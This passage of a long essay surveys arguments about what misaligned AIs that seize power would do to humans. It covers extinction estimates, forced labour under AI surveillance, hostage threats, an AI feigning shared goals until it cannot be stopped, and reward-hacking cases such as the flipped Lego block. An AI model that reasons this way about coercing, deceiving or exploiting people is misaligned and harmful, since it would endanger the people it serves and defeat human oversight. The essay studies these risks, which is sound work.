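Soares also asks why simulators would reward kindness to humans rather than, say, the building of giant gold obelisks. He suspects that whether humanity succeeds is already close to settled, so there may be almost no branches with a different result. He calculates that if success depended on 75 coin tosses all coming up heads, humans in the branches that succeeded would struggle to secure a single star for those in the branches that failed, even by giving up everything they owned. Matolcsi answers that the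 AI should consider every civilisation roughly like this one, including those whose histories diverged from it 200 years ago.

Commenters on Matolcsi's proposal added that an AI could plan to run its own simulations to cancel out those run by humans. They also doubted that people, once safe, would keep a promise they had made when frightened. Greenblatt notes that an AI would have to care about at least some of these arrangements, and it isn't obvious that it would. His case relies more on trade than on kindness, but trade is more speculative because it depends on buyers nobody has observed and on an AI that takes them seriously.

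### When a small motive isn't enough

Greenblatt puts the chance that a small motive would fail to protect people from the AI's industry at around 20%. One reason is that the AI might be impatient. If a month's delay lost it more than a millionth of what it valued, a tiny motive might not be strong enough to make it wait. He adds that most kinds of impatience would also make a takeover less likely, since an impatient AI has less to gain from power that takes a long time to win and more reason to accept a deal from humans.

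Competition could have the same effect. If all the AIs slowed down for a month, they would together lose almost nothing, but an AI that slowed down alone could lose much of its share to the others. In 2023, Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead.

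The AI might also never act on a small wish to keep humans alive. People and organisations almost never act on wishes that are extremely small, cheap to fulfil and unrelated to their other activities, partly because arranging it is more trouble than it is worth to them. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might be better placed to act on such wishes, and he considers this kind of failure plausible but unlikely.

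A small motive to spare humans would also do little to prevent killing that helped the AI to win. Matolcsi says his imagined AI wouldn't drop a nuclear bomb on Papua New Guinea for no reason, but his bargain wouldn't stop it from bombing the United States if that brought it closer to ruling the world. A slightly better chance of controlling the universe is worth far more to the AI than any number of planets he could offer.

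### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt calls his estimates "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. All his figures assume that misaligned AIs have taken over. He defines extinction as the takeover leading to the death of every human within 300 years. He counts people as dead if an AI turns them into someone extremely different without their informed consent, or copies them into a computer when they wouldn't accept this on reflection.

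He starts with industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and an 80% chance that a small motive is enough. Together these make roughly 70%. He also gives perhaps a 30% chance that the motive is large, meaning more than one part in a thousand, and thinks this cuts the risk that the motive isn't enough from 20% to about 15%. The possibility that the AIs don't want to expand quickly lowers the overall risk a little more. He ends up with about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

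AIs might also actively want to kill people, or do something to them that amounts to killing. Training focuses an AI heavily on humans and could leave it with some odd goal about them. Greenblatt thinks most AIs would, on reflection, not want anything as specific as a particular fate for the people now alive, so he adds only 8% to his estimate of the chance of many deaths and 4% to that of extinction.

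The takeover itself might kill most people or almost nobody. A weaker AI would have more need to kill to be sure of winning. Failed attempts by other AIs could also kill many people, for example in a pandemic. But an AI that gains power gradually may do better by keeping human allies, and Greenblatt points out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. If industry doesn't cause extinction, he guesses that takeover kills 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

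| Cause of death | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | About 30% |
| AIs that want people dead | 8% | 4% | No separate figure |
| The takeover itself | No separate figure | 5% | About 25% |
| All causes | No separate figure | About 25% | About 50% |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, or roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected death toll to about half of humanity. Christiano's 50%, which people sometimes quote alongside this estimate, is the chance that a takeover kills billions.

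### Lower odds and a more divided forecast

The result depends heavily on the 85%. The reader who raised the point about happy aliens shares many of Greenblatt's intuitions but puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. They assign about 1% to care left over from training, 1% to trade with humans in other branches, and 5 to 10% to trade with aliens. If the Redwood Research calculation uses 12.5% instead of 85%, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough falls from about 70% to 10%, and extinction becomes by far the most likely result.

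The same reader gives an example of an AI with the right kind of slight care. It counts killing one person as a loss of 1, and it values a star at 10 if humans use it and 1,000 if the AI does. For this AI, killing eight billion people would be a greater loss than losing the solar system, but a far smaller one than losing the reachable universe. It would slow its expansion to spare them and give them nothing beyond what they needed. The reader thinks developers could produce such an AI only if their alignment work had gone very well, in which case there would have been no takeover. Christiano and Greenblatt disagree because they regard slight care as a common by-product of messy training, which developers could get without succeeding at alignment.

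Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault, in his MIRI essay on sunlight, involves almost the same sum as Christiano's $100 a year. It doesn't contradict Christiano, because it concerns only spenders who have no interest in what the money would achieve. Yudkowsky does argue against relying on luck, however. If Arnault kept spending $77 on random things, he would run out of money after little more than two billion purchases, and there are far more possible things than that. Similarly, an AI could have a great many small, arbitrary preferences without having one for keeping humans alive. Christiano had already argued that humans wouldn't be an arbitrary choice, since they would have created the AI, interacted with it and looked like important actors in its world.

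John Clark Levin's 2026 forecast differs from Greenblatt's mainly in how it spreads probability across death tolls. Levin gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions. These figures don't assume a takeover. If one happens, he expects about 89% of people to die. That fits if nearly everyone dies in the 29% and about half do in the 8%, since (29 + 4) / 37 is about 89%. This leaves almost no room for a takeover with few deaths, which Greenblatt considers possible.

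Levin doubts that people would stand by while industry boiled the oceans. He thinks they would fight, and either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. Billions would die as a side effect while the rest survived only if the AI cared just enough to disarm people without killing them, but too little to avoid those billions of deaths. He also thinks defences tend to hold and then collapse, as when a pandemic overwhelms the hospitals that had kept deaths low, and he points out that about half of all fatal airliner accidents kill everyone on board.

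His last reason is that a rogue superintelligence might be no more rational than today's AIs are when they defy people. He says those AIs have usually lapsed into something like delusion or a malicious persona. Such irrationality would weaken the method of counting galaxies and any other argument from low cost, including Greenblatt's. The point about resistance does less damage to Greenblatt's argument, which assumes that the AIs already hold effectively all power when their industry becomes dangerous.

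Both men say the difference between their estimates shouldn't much affect what people do about AI. Shulman thinks the difference still matters for honesty, because most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies.

### Alive, but on what terms

Even in Greenblatt's better cases, humans lose power permanently and the future is probably much worse than it could have been. People might live in shelters on a ruined planet. In an earlier reply to Soares, he wrote that if an AI spent only a tiny fraction of its resources on humans, hundreds of millions of people might well die in the conflict, after which the AI would round up most of the survivors and let them choose between being frozen and being killed.

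If a slight wish to save people can succeed because saving them takes few resources, a slight wish to do something harmful with them can succeed for the same reason. The commenter who compared apples and peaches gave examples of other wishes an AI might have, such as making Earth beautiful, making its inhabitants as law-abiding as possible, or creating plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant, and expected humans to die in each case. But a personal assistant needs someone to assist, so an AI with that last wish might keep people alive and make sure they always needed help. The usefulness claim would predict their extinction, because the AI would have no practical use for them.

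Third parties might not pay for human welfare either. Matolcsi would offer ten planets to an AI that left humans alone in a nice way, but another buyer, such as a collector, might pay only for humans to exist. A commenter on one of Soares's posts observed that kind aliens might not be the only bidders, and that others could have frightening ideas about what to do with human minds. Greenblatt mentions that someone could pay the AI to harm humans as a threat. He thinks this is unlikely, but says the results would probably be worse than death.

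His headline figures don't measure any of this. Some of the worst cases count as deaths, such as an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it, and he adds in a footnote that living people could also suffer fates as bad as death or worse. The half of humanity he expects to survive therefore includes people in misery, and he doesn't estimate how many. He also thinks goals about humans that an AI retains from training could make the universe as a whole somewhat worse than an empty one, though probably much less bad than one in which an AI tried to maximize suffering.

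## The case that an AI which needs humans would make them suffer

An AI that needs living people has a much stronger reason to keep them alive than the weak motives Christiano and Greenblatt describe. If the usefulness claim is right, the people it kept alive would suffer.

Because the AI in this scenario values people only as a means, it would accept any amount of suffering that made them more productive or reduced the resources needed to keep them. It might use them as workers, test subjects or hostages. Their treatment would depend on what the AI needed them for, how well they could do it while miserable, and how soon something else could replace them.

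### Labour before there are enough robots

An AI could outthink everyone and still have very few machines to act with. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note published by Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to take over mental work before physical work. Once developers have trained a powerful AI, they can run millions of copies of it, but building millions of humanoid robots would take years, even from a perfect design. The note describes AI systems directing human workers in the meantime. The workers wear cameras and microphones so that the AI can watch them in real time and tell each of them what to do. The AI also uses the recordings to redesign factories, and it coordinates large numbers of people on complicated projects.

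Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Bringing average workers closer to the level of the best would roughly double output, and better-run organisations would triple it. Output might double again as people whose mental work was no longer needed moved into manual jobs.

This forecast is for an ordinary economy, not one that a misaligned AI has seized. Even so, according to one footnote, higher productivity might reduce freedom and other things people value. According to another, pay might become more equal, because people who follow an AI's instructions are easier to replace with one another. That would also weaken each worker's bargaining position. An AI that had taken power could use the same sensors to catch anyone who slowed down, which would make forced labour much easier to run.

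An AI would stop needing human workers once robots could do all their work. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that robots building other robots could at first double their numbers about once a year. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, or about ten years at that rate. They also expect the growth rate itself to double after every one to five doublings. If it doubled after every three, the thousandfold increase would take about five and a half years.

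Binder (2026) reaches a similar rate by a different method in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The transition would begin more slowly, because robots and the machine tools needed to make them are scarce today. Binder thinks more people might work in factories during the building boom.

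The AI would have a strong incentive to replace human workers. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour, so it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks. An AI that used forced labour would save less by switching. If it spent only $2 an hour to feed and house its workers, the robot would take 15,000 hours, or about 20 months, to pay for itself. The AI might therefore keep badly treated workers longer than well-paid ones, but probably not for generations.

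Some tasks might take longer to automate. Binder supposes that people must still do one task in 20. Everyone freed from the other 19 could move to that one, so production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. If production doubled every year, this would take a little over four years, and he expects machines to be able to do the last tasks by then. During those years, an AI that wanted to grow as fast as possible would have work for almost everybody.

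### Information and experiments

People are also a source of information. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) tries to persuade future AIs that exterminating humanity isn't in their interest, partly because every person carries a lot of unique information that an AI might never be able to reconstruct. An AI might need people to simulate the human past accurately, and it could use those simulations to estimate what kinds of alien AI it might meet in space. Turchin also suggests that an early AI might use living brains as computers, since they do complex work on very little energy.

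An AI's experiments on humans could be painful for the same reason that animal testing is. Studying how a body responds to injury, or a mind to fear, often requires causing the injury or fear. An AI that gave no weight to its subjects' suffering would relieve their pain only if doing so improved the results.

But experiments need only a sample of people, not billions, and researchers usually learn less from each new subject than from the last. Information about humans might also survive after humans die. Turchin estimates that an AI could store it in a few milligrams of advanced computing material, while a space base for even a small group of living people might weigh several thousand tonnes. A very capable AI might need few new experiments because it could infer so much from existing records, although nobody knows how far such inference can go. It could also experiment on simulated minds,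 and any suffering would then no longer depend on living humans.

Turchin quotes a Reddit user who tried to imagine the worst realistic version of human livestock. The user suggested that an AI might farm people for biological parts, such as brain tissue, that it found hard to make artificially, but thought that breeding whole humans for this would become unnecessary rather quickly.

### Hostages

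A hostage is useful only if somebody else cares what happens to the hostage and has something to offer. An AI that had already defeated everyone would have nobody on Earth to threaten. Threats therefore belong mainly to worlds with several powerful agents, where a misaligned AI might face a human government or another AI that cares about people. (Distant parties, such as the simulators and aliens in Greenblatt's discussion, are a possible exception.)

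Suppose an AI demands something worth *D* to it and expects the other side to give in with probability *q*. If the other side refuses, the AI loses *c* by carrying out the threat, including the resources it uses and any losses from retaliation. The threat is worth making if *qD* is greater than (1 − *q*)*c*. Threatening greater harm may raise *q*, so the AI has a reason to threaten many people with extreme harm.

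If the other side gives in, the AI gets what it wants without carrying out the threat, though the hostages may already have suffered in captivity. The worst outcome is that the other side refuses and the AI carries out the threat. Hurting people at that point wouldn't help the AI get what it first demanded, so it would do so only if it had committed itself in advance or wanted others to take its next threat seriously. If it were certain that the other side would always refuse, *q* would be zero and it would have no reason to make the threat, so a firm policy of refusal can be a defence.

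An online post discussed whether AI might inflict extreme suffering on people now alive. One commenter argued that if even a single AI is aligned with human values, other AIs may have an incentive to torment living humans in order to blackmail it. The risk would then depend on how likely it is that several powerful AIs exist at once. The poster replied that someone would first have to solve alignment, a second AI would have to appear before the first controlled the world, and the misaligned AI would have to prefer this kind of blackmail to its other options. If the victims were simulated, the misaligned AI would also have to prove that they were conscious, because the threat would fail if the aligned AI doubted that they could suffer.

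The commenter still thought such blackmail likely in a world with 10 to 100 AIs, and added that AIs would foresee the danger and hide what they wanted. Neither humans nor other AIs would then know which AIs were aligned. The commenter didn't explain the figure of 10 to 100. Having many AIs makes it more likely that one cares about people and that none controls everything, but it doesn't mean the rest would choose blackmail over trade or open war. Secrecy would also make blackmail harder, since the blackmailer wouldn't know which AI to threaten.

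Living humans have one advantage over simulated ones as hostages because nobody doubts that living humans can suffer. An AI also can't replace them with something that takes fewer resources, because their value comes from another agent's concern for those particular people. Better technology would end the need for human workers, but human hostages would keep their value until one side won, the two sides settled, or the side that cares about them had nothing left to concede. If rival powers never settled, that could take a very long time.

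### Why a weaker AI might cause more suffering

According to a March 2026 LessWrong post, a misaligned AI that defeats humanity would cause more suffering if it were less capable. This contradicts the usual assumption that a more capable misaligned AI is worse in every way.

The argument compares misaligned AIs that turn against humanity and eventually win, according to how capable they are when they turn. A very capable one might have nanotechnology (machines that build things at the scale of molecules) and could kill everyone within hours or days, before most people understood what was happening. An AI only just strong enough to win would have to fight a long war with cruder weapons, and people would suffer throughout.

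On this view, what happens to people during and after the war is more important. The weaker AI can't build everything it needs from scratch, so it has to use what already exists, including humans. It might use them as workers, as a means of modelling human behaviour, or as parts of systems that it can't yet build. Training might also have left it with a distorted preference about something like humans, which it would have to satisfy with real humans. A stronger AI could make machines to do the work and artificial substitutes to satisfy the preference, so it wouldn't need to keep people alive and would probably kill them quickly.

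The argument draws a parallel with factory farming, with humans as the livestock. Earlier writers on s-risk had mostly used factory farming as a model for the mass production of digital minds. People keep animals for protein and leather because they can't yet make these things from scratch as cheaply and in the same quantities. With much better technology, they wouldn't need the animals.

Dogs are a similar case, although what people want from them is less material. People castrate dogs, confine them and breed them into shapes that cause chronic pain. Owners might want companionship or status, which a far more advanced civilisation could perhaps provide without a dog. In both cases, the animals suffer because people have to rely on creatures with interests of their own. Cultured meat, synthetic fabrics and self-driving vehicles are early steps towards ending that reliance.

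If this is right, the AI that would cause the most suffering is one of intermediate capability, strong enough to defeat humanity but too weak to do it quickly or to manage without people afterwards. Delaying failure would then be worthwhile even if alignment will probably fail in the end, because an AI that goes wrong later is likely to be more capable and so to cause less suffering. This would add to the usual reason for delay, which is that researchers might use the time to solve alignment.

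The AI's capability when it goes wrong matters, not how fast AI is improving. Rapid development could still go wrong early, leaving a moderately capable AI to struggle through the worst stage, and slow development could go wrong late.

The main objection is that there might be a warning shot: a weaker AI might rebel and fail, or do so much visible damage that governments act before a stronger one appears. The reply is that humans stop the AI in these cases, and the argument is only about cases where the AI wins. How much the objection matters in practice depends on how likely humanity is to make good use of a warning, which the argument leaves open.

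This reply saves the argument but weakens its practical conclusion, because a decision about delay has to cover both sets of cases. Suppose a weaker AI has a 20% chance of winning and would cause ten units of suffering if it won, while a stronger one has a 90% chance and would cause one unit. Delay then reduces expected suffering from 2 units to 0.9. But if the weaker AI would cause only three units, its expected suffering is 0.6 units, and delay increases that to 0.9. In both examples, delay also makes human extinction much more likely, unless people use the extra time to solve alignment.

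A commenter pointed out that the argument doesn't apply to an AI that wants humans to suffer. The reply was that such an AI would be almost equally bad however weak it was at first, because it would grow strong and the early stage would hardly count. But an AI that only uses people would also keep improving, so it would need living humans only for a time. This limits how much suffering the weaker AI could add.

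The argument also assumes that the stronger AI's substitutes wouldn't suffer. If the AI built artificial beings to satisfy a preference about humans, and those beings could feel, there might be as much suffering or more.

### What happened to animals

Humans gained power over many less intelligent species and had a use for only some of them, so their treatment of animals is the closest thing to a test of the usefulness claim. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected records of extinctions after humans arrived as a starting point for estimating the risk from AI. *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (DeLong, 2026) quotes the journalist Annie Lowrey's figures for working animals. The table also includes DiGiovanni's figure for animals killed for meat.

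| Animals | Main use to humans | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Megafauna (very large animals) | Hunting, where there was any | Half of the species died out shortly after humans arrived |
| All mammal species today | None, for most of them | About 16% could be extinct within 100 years |
| Horses and their relatives on US farms | Pulling and carrying | From 26,493,000 in 1915 to 700,000 a century later |
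| Land animals raised for meat | Food | People killed about 70 billion a year by 2020 |

These figures seem at first to support the usefulness claim. Many wild species have died out or may soon do so, while people breed farm animals in enormous numbers and often keep them in miserable conditions. The number of farm horses fell by more than 97% as motor vehicles and tractors took over their work. A population can shrink like that without mass slaughter if owners stop breeding replacements.

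The megafauna fit this pattern less well. Freitas-Groff notes that disease, predation and over-harvesting seem to have driven many of the extinctions caused by animal species. Over-harvesting is a kind of use, so some species may have died out partly because they were useful to humans. Hunters have to kill the animals they use, and when nobody owns the herd, they have little reason to leave enough alive to breed. Usefulness leads to something like a factory farm only when the user can control the population and benefits from keeping it going.

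The record also gives mixed support to the March 2026 argument. Better technology freed most farm horses from work, which fits the argument, but people have also used it to raise more chickens and pigs in closer confinement. The argument could still hold if humanity is in the middle stage and will eventually give up livestock too, but the figures don't show when that stage ends, for humans or for an AI.

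The comparison has limits. A miserable chicken still provides meat, but a human worker's output often depends on skill, attention and some willingness to cooperate. Humans can also explain what they want, organise and plan revenge, so an AI would gain more from cooperating with them than with animals, and would take a greater risk by holding them captive.

The record also comes from a single species, humans. The other great apes haven't caused extinctions of this kind, so Freitas-Groff also calculates an average across all eight great ape species, which reduces the megafauna figure from 50% to about 6%. Averaging across 450 primate species reduces it to about 0.1%. His study measures extinction and control of resources, not how surviving animals fare. He also points out that humans may get to design the AI, whereas no animal designed humans.

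Economists also disagree about the comparison with horses. In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht (2026) disputes the popular argument that AI will do to workers what tractors did to horses. One difference is that engines could replace horses almost completely, while people can move to whatever work machines still do badly. More AI can then raise how much each person produces, although wages can still fall if the prices of what people make fall faster than their output rises. Like the argument from comparative advantage, this assumes that workers can choose their jobs and keep their pay.

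### Paying people instead of forcing them

An AI that needed people might do better by paying them. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Katja Grace (2023) questions the common objection that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants. She argues that ants could do plenty worth paying for, such as cleaning pipes, mending small cracks or moving out of houses when asked. A colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, which she prices at around $3 in sugar. She guesses that for $5 a day the colony could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria's floor, while human cleaners charge about $35 an hour.

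In Grace's view, people don't hire ants because they can't tell them what to do or promise them sugar for doing it. An AI could talk to humans, so she thinks this obstacle wouldn't apply. It also couldn't get most kinds of useful work just by seizing what people own. Grace accepts that AI may eventually do everything humans can do, but she points out that this might happen well after it becomes very powerful. People could have many small uses in the meantime.

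Grace's argument is good evidence that an AI could trade with humans, but weaker evidence that it would treat them well, because an AI that can make offers can also make threats. Her own example of a simple and useful message to ants is "go over there and we won't kill you". The ants would be better off than if nobody had warned them, but most people wouldn't call this a fair trade.

Dogs and cats may be a closer comparison than ants, because both have long been useful to people, and people can train dogs. People give them food, shelter and sometimes medical care in return for guarding, herding or catching mice. But people still breed some of them in ways that cause pain, and treat many other useful animals far worse.

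Paying people is more likely to work better than forcing them when their work is hard to supervise. Turchin observes that modern economies motivate people mostly with money and use punishment mainly to deter crime, because threats are a poor way to get people to carry out complex plans. But under the constant monitoring that Davidson and Hadshar describe, an AI could break a complex plan into simple steps and check each one, so forced labour might work better than it does now.

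The AI's power also matters. If people still run the power stations and can refuse to work, the AI has to take account of what they want. It also has to do this if it shares the world with other powers that enforce contracts, because a deal may then be less risky than a fight. Turchin suggests that an AI could get whatever it wanted from people by selling them treatments for ageing.

Binder makes a related point about governments, which have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. That need has helped to hold governments accountable, while rulers who live on oil money can more easily ignore their people. On this view, being needed protects people, and they are in danger when they no longer are. But being needed doesn't always protect them, since rulers who needed labour have also taken it by force.

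### Keeping people in case they are useful

Turchin also argues that humans' usefulness doesn't have to be large or certain. Killing everyone can't be undone, whereas an AI that spares them can always change its mind later. He sets this out as a sum in which the utility of preserving humans has to stay above zero for as long as the AI exists:

*U*(preserving humans) = *U*(satisfying the owners of a simulation) + *U*(other uses of humans) + *U*(honouring acausal deals) − *U*(permanently preventing risks from humans) − *U*(human atoms and habitat)

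He argues that the last term is tiny. At ten tonnes of material per person, a space habitat for all of humanity would weigh about 100 billion tonnes, and the Earth weighs 60 billion times as much. He considers the risk from humans a bigger problem, especially for a "young" AI that has begun to improve itself but people could still switch off. He advises such an AI to make itself indestructible instead of killing anyone, since mass killing would increase resistance.

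He concludes that keeping some humans alive will always be worth more to an AI than killing them. But he describes the value of humans as small and speculative, and his calculation doesn't show that it must exceed the value of killing them, which is also very small. His argument would also support keeping only some people. A reply to a similar open letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, accepts that a few of these arguments are valid reasons to keep some humans, but far fewer than there are now.

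Turchin's sum also has no separate term for how people feel. If an AI wanted humans only because they might turn out to be useful, keeping them in a locked habitat might be enough. He also asks the AI to prevent suffering and respect what people want, but he relies on simulators and acausal deals to motivate it. Commenting on *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, one reader worried that such arguments exchange a risk of extinction for a risk of suffering, since they might not lead an AI to give people lives worth living. The reader wasn't confident that the appeals would change either risk.

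### How much suffering this could cause

If an AI kept eight billion people in misery for ten years while it built its robots, the total would be 80 billion person-years of suffering. That could well be the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, but by the earlier comparison with farming, it would probably still fall far short of an s-risk.

Once an AI has good machines, it has little reason to keep people for much longer, or to create far more of them, for labour or experiments. It could have reason to do both if it were using them to threaten an opponent, because their suffering would put pressure on the opponent and a threat to create more victims might add to it. An AI might also go on needing people if they were part of what its objective measured.

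## The case that a goal almost right about humans is worse than an unrelated one

Developers who want AI to benefit people will naturally try to give it an objective that measures something about those people, such as their happiness or approval. Some researchers think that an objective that is almost right could be worse than an unrelated one.

### Goals achieved in ways nobody wanted

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for an AI achieving its programmers' stated goal in a way they would hate. The philosopher John Danaher summarises Bostrom's examples for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Programmers tell an AI to make people smile, expecting it to tell jokes, but it freezes everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin because that takes less effort. They forbid it to interfere with the muscles, so it stimulates the part of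 the brain that controls them. They tell it to make people happy instead, and it puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains and stimulates them continuously.

Katja Grace points out in *Superintelligence 12*, her notes for a reading group on the book, that the idea is much older than AI. Wishes go wrong this way in stories about genies and in the story of King Midas, who wished for gold.

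Bostrom expects a superintelligence to know what its programmers meant, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what they meant. It might study their intentions only to pretend to share them until it was too strong to stop. One reader of Grace's notes replied that someone could tell the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual. An AI that couldn't understand the end of that instruction wouldn't understand the beginning either. This is a good answer to anyone who expects the AI to misunderstand, but Bostrom expects it to understand and not care. The reader's instruction would help only if developers could make the AI want to follow all of it.

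Bostrom's examples also assume that programmers write the goal down and the AI takes it literally. Danaher mentions critics who think developers needn't build AI like that, and language models get their behaviour mostly from training. But training can go wrong in a similar way. DeepMind (2020) describes an AI that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down instead of stacking it.

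The failure is harder to notice when the measure is human judgement. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise texts, using paid labellers' choices of the best summary out of four. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the texts. Labellers preferred its summaries of news articles to human-written ones 84% of the time, although the researchers thought the human ones captured the message better. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labellers could work fastest by picking whichever summary copied the text.

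*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) gives an example that affects people more directly. Users' well-being is difficult to measure, so engineers design recommender systems to maximise clicks or viewing time instead. YouTube emphasised viewing time so much that users became less satisfied.

### A happiness survey, step by step

In one scenario from the essay on *The Policy*, an AI maximises average scores on happiness surveys. Suppose ten people rate their happiness from zero to ten. Nine say six and one says two, so the average is 5.6. The AI could try to cheer up the tenth person, which might take years. If it leaves that person out of the next survey, or kills them, the average rises to 6 at once. It can then threaten the other nine until they all say ten. The survey records only people's answers, so a ten given out of fear raises the average as much as a sincere one.

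Once everyone answers ten, the average can't rise any further, but the AI might not stop there. Bostrom argues that a rational AI could never be completely certain it had achieved even a limited goal, so it would keep using resources to make sure. This AI could do this by guarding people against illness, accidents and changes of mind. It would have no reason to let them lead ordinary lives, because ordinary life makes people's answers vary.

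It would also have no reason to create more people, since one person who always says ten gives the same average as eight billion who do. An AI that maximised the total of all the answers would gain ten points for every extra respondent, so it would keep creating them until it ran out of resources. It might also replace people with simpler beings that gave the same answer. If the respondents were miserable, the first AI would leave a small number of people suffering, while the second could create suffering on the scale of an s-risk.

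Neither AI has suffering as a goal, so how people feel depends on what the objective measures. An AI that measured pleasure directly and wired everyone's brain to produce it would destroy most of what people value in life, but its victims might feel wonderful. If it measured smiles or survey answers instead, its victims could feel anything. Perverse instantiation alone therefore doesn't show that a goal about humans leads to suffering.

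### Tomasik's near misses

Yudkowsky compares a goal that is 90% right to a phone number with nine of its ten digits correct, which won't reach someone who is 90% like the person being called. A wrong number does little harm, but Brian Tomasik argues in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, that an AI with almost the right values could cause far more suffering than one whose values have nothing to do with humans. He calls this a "near miss", meaning that it falls just short of success.

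Most possible AI goals don't involve minds. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would fill space with paperclips, which can't suffer. Humans care about creatures that think and feel, so an AI with something like human values might fill space with such creatures. If its values are slightly wrong, it may make their lives terrible. DiGiovanni adds that most alignment failures would leave an AI indifferent to suffering, but training that almost succeeds makes suffering matter a great deal to its decisions. A further error could then make it seek suffering instead of avoiding it.

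Tomasik gives two examples. In SignFlip, an AI contains a utility function *V*, a formula that scores every possible future and perfectly captures human values. Humans tell the AI to maximise *V*. A cosmic ray then strikes the computer and changes a plus to a minus, so the AI maximises −*V* instead. It now pursues the future with the lowest *V* score, which is by definition the worst one it can reach. It spreads through every galaxy it can reach and fills them with torment, death and everything else that humans consider evil.

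If an AI's goal is flipped so that it minimises what humans value, a more accurate description of those values makes the result worse. An AI with a poor description would minimise the wrong thing and might do no more harm than a paperclip maximiser. If campaigners had persuaded humanity that insects matter, the flipped AI would torment insects as well.

Tomasik calls SignFlip a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would guard against errors caused by cosmic rays. Human slips worry him slightly more, though separate teams could each write out the function and compare results. He gives a real example from Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, when an aide asked whether an email telling the campaign chairman, John Podesta, to change his password was genuine. An IT staffer meant to type "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and attackers got into the account,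 whereas a reply of pure gibberish would have done no harm.

In MisconfiguredMinds, humans ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible. The AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the brains it builds are prone to severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects much less suffering in each region of space than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause suffering. In Baumann's terms, MisconfiguredMinds is an incidental s-risk and SignFlip is an agential one.

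Concern for animals could make this second case worse too. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so on a crude count an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power it needs for one human. If it had learned to value a cow more than 1/28 as much as a human, it might fill the universe with cows, which would result in more suffering.

The safest moral theory to give an AI would be different for a sign flip and for MisconfiguredMinds. Classical utilitarians weigh happiness against suffering, while negative utilitarians aim only to reduce suffering. A sign flip would turn either goal into maximising suffering. A goal that counted only happiness would be safer, because after the flip an AI could minimise happiness by leaving the universe empty. In MisconfiguredMinds, however, the negative utilitarian goal is the safest, because it wouldn't call for filling the universe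 with happy creatures.

Similar things happen without AI. Some Buddhists free captive animals as an act of mercy, and the practice has grown into a trade. Hunters trap birds for customers to release, then often trap the same birds again. This trade wouldn't exist if people didn't care about the birds, though Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals prevents more suffering overall than it causes.

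The victims in his two AI examples suffer because the AI's goal concerns minds like theirs, not because they do useful work for it. Most of them would be new beings rather than people who were alive when the AI took power.

### Why more alignment work might raise the risk

Tomasik draws a curve to show how near-miss risk might change with the amount of alignment research, which aims to give AI the goals its developers intend. He compares it to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a government collects no revenue at a tax rate of 0% or 100% and the most somewhere in between. With no alignment research, he supposes that humanity gets something like a paperclip maximiser, and near-miss risk is practically zero. With perfect alignment research, the AI shares human values exactly, and the risk is zero. In between, the risk rises to a peak and then falls. A little more research could therefore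 increase or reduce the risk, depending on which side of the peak humanity is on.

The curve has no numbers, and Tomasik doesn't say where the peak is. The curve also starts with near-miss risk at zero, which is doubtful for AI as developers now build it. They train language models on human writing and then on human approval, partly to make a product people will use, so even a company that did no safety research might produce an AI with goals partly about people. Near-miss risk would then start above zero, and alignment research might reduce it from the beginning.

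DiGiovanni gives near misses as one reason to doubt that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks. Malicious people could also misuse an obedient AI, and an AI with typical human values might spread life through space without doing much to reduce the suffering in it. Tomasik doesn't recommend doing less alignment research. He thinks anyone worried about near misses could achieve more by studying how to avoid them, including through Yudkowsky's principle of keeping an AI's design far from any design that would cause outcomes worse than extinction.

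Tomasik's curve doesn't support the stronger conclusion in the essay on *The Policy*, that half-successful training is more likely to lead to s-risk than to extinction. Partial success could greatly increase the chance of an s-risk, but extinction could still be more likely.

### Tomasik's one-in-a-million calculation

Tomasik also asks whether giving an AI concern about suffering could do more harm than good. Suppose that by default the future will contain a millionth of the suffering possible. An AI that opposed suffering could at best prevent that millionth. If its goal were reversed, it would create as much suffering as possible, a million times the default amount.

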